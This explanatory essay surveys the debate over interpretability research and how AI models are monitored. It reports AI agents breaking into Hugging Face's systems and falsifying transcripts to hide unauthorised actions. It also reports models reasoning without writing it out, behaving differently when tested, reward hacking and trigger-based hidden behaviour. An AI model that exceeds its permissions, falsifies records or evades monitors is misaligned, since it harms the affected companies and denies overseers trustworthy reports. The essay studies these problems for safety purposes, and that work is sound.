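Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour came from this kind of written reasoning. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will need to inspect activations instead.

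Another reason is that investigators now have real incidents to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was taking into account when it acted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. METR couldn't run the main model, and the published reports don't mention anyone examining its activations.

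Lindsey's team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Its work at other levels of abstraction includes what Anthropic calls natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into readable text. If the translation is accurate, it could help an investigator long before anyone knows which weights produced the activations.

### Starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, thinks the field chose the wrong goal. He applies the objection about emergence to research practice, arguing that complex systems are better studied from the top down. Because of his doubts, he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, he welcomed it, said the outcome was entirely foreseeable and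 blamed it on the field's excessive deference to Olah.

The steering example supports Hendrycks, since the researchers began with a high-level concept and found a direction for it. But they knew which concept to look for, because people had speculated for years that models might recognise tests, and a score of exactly 0% was a strong hint. A top-down search is less useful for finding a danger nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind's team still values autoencoders for this purpose, because they can reveal concepts that researchers didn't expect.

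The team's change of course is also weaker evidence for Hendrycks's view than it may seem. It shows that progress toward complete explanations has been slow, but a slow method may still be the only way to answer certain questions.

### The case for continuing

Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote in a personal capacity, gives two main reasons to keep aiming for full understanding. The first is that it helps when something unexpected goes wrong. Programmers often look for a bug by printing a few values, rerunning the program and guessing what happened. Each run reveals little, and the guesses can be badly wrong. A debugger lets them stop the program and inspect it directly, which often shows that several of their assumptions were false. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same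 behaviour. For example, a model that is honest and a model that only acts honestly while it expects to be tested may give identical answers.

His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Otherwise they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random until the error disappears. The steering vector is open to this criticism. It worked on Sonnet 4.5, but developers can't tell from that which later models it will fail on.

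To show progress, Gao compares the 2022 indirect-object circuit with the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons, while the older circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained its models to be simple. He hopes that researchers would learn from a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 how to build one at the level of GPT-2.

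Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, so they use weaker tests and can gradually make them harder. This creates an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may do better work and still get a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. But until some method scores above zero on the strictest tests, researchers can't use them to tell whether the field is getting closer to full understanding.

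One commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because models contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Restricting the goal to one question at a time doesn't solve this, because being certain of an answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. And if Gao would accept strong evidence instead of certainty, the commenter sees little reason to call the work "ambitious" and the alternative "pragmatic". This is a good objection to the goal of complete understanding by a person, but it is weaker against the Alignment Research Center's standard, which requires only that a program be able to use the explanation.

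Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects to the way Google DeepMind's team chooses its projects. The team asks how a project would lead to safer AI, whether its members are especially suited to it, and whether it would produce useful results in time. Ngo expects these questions to discourage people from doing important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. He later clarified that his broader complaint was mainly about other parts of AI safety, and that he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than those.

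Google DeepMind's team concedes that objections like Ngo's may be right, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do. But the team thinks interpretability already has too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. Their compromise is to explore freely for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective task that tests what they found. Lindsey's team limits exploration less and uses objective tasks mostly at the end, to confirm a finding. The examples of Newton and Darwin also leave out the curious people whose work led nowhere, so they don't show how often curiosity-driven work succeeds.

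### Where they disagree

Some of this dispute is about facts, including how quickly explanations are improving. Google DeepMind's team says most existing methods struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning by agents in complex environments. Gao points to simpler circuits. Both can be right, since circuits have become much simpler, but only in small models. Cammarata is more optimistic about large models and reports similarly clear neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He describes his retrained InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, but it is an image classifier, and he hasn't made the same claim about a language model.

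They also disagree about whether partial understanding is enough. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks have a clear structure that determines the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore the tail or just limit its influence. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other safety methods filling the gaps. If the two figures are independent, the chance of noticing a given concept at a given moment is 81%. A second method that catches half of the remainder would raise this to about 90%. The calculation assumes that the model isn't trying to hide anything, because a model that is could evade both methods at once. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to fail eventually.

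The last factual question is when dangerous systems will arrive and what they will look like. Google DeepMind's team thinks that AGI may arrive fairly soon and that, if it does, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. If so, current models are good test subjects and ten-year projects are less attractive. Gao expects future systems to differ more from today's, which favours knowledge that carries over to them. One supporter of his essay considers a project promising if it could produce useful results in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Amodei, like Google DeepMind's team, thought time was short, but in 2025 he took this as a reason to pursue the complete scan faster.

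Other differences are only about priorities. Two people could agree on every forecast above and still disagree on how many researchers should work on a project with a small chance of a very large benefit. Google DeepMind's team wants reverse engineering to be one bet among many. The team doesn't think the work should stop, and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment. Anthropic's team is continuing basic research on how models think and generalise. Gao calls his goal a big bet and accepts that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

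Everyone involved also accepts that explanations need testing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) show that probes, autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and used standard statistics to find brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing every explanation with specific alternatives. This applies to steering vectors as much as to circuits.

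### Which safety claims need a near-complete account

How much researchers need to understand depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| This model has a hidden goal | One mechanism, confirmed by changing it |
| This model disabled a script because its instructions conflicted | An account of one behaviour that fits better than rival accounts |
| This monitor catches most cheating of a known kind | Measured error rates on realistic cases |
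| This safety method will work on the next model | An account of why it works and what it depends on |
| This model will never deceive its users | A near-complete account, or a proven limit on what the unexplained parts can do |

The first three claims need only partial understanding. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes Goodfire trained to detect this signal can be useful even if nobody knows how the model comes to cheat, but they could miss a new kind of cheating that lacks the signal.

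Finding a problem is also much easier than ruling one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

A high faithfulness score doesn't provide such a guarantee. Suppose a model behaves differently after a trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens, and that an explanation leaves the trigger out. Even if the explanation's loss is 10 nats worse whenever the trigger occurs, its average loss rises by only

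10 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000001 nats

No score based on average loss would reveal the omission in practice.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. If a model passes all of N randomly chosen tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. After a million tests, that limit is three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when tested.

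Ruling out a behaviour doesn't require explaining everything in a model, however. To show that a model will refuse a dangerous request, researchers don't need to know how it chooses between "a" and "an", but they do need to know how much the unexplained parts could interfere. Suppose that, on every dangerous request, the explained parts favour refusal over compliance by at least 5 logits. If the unexplained parts can never shift this by more than 2, the model will always favour refusal. If they could shift it by 10, the explanation doesn't rule out compliance. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues set limits of this general kind, but only for very small networks.
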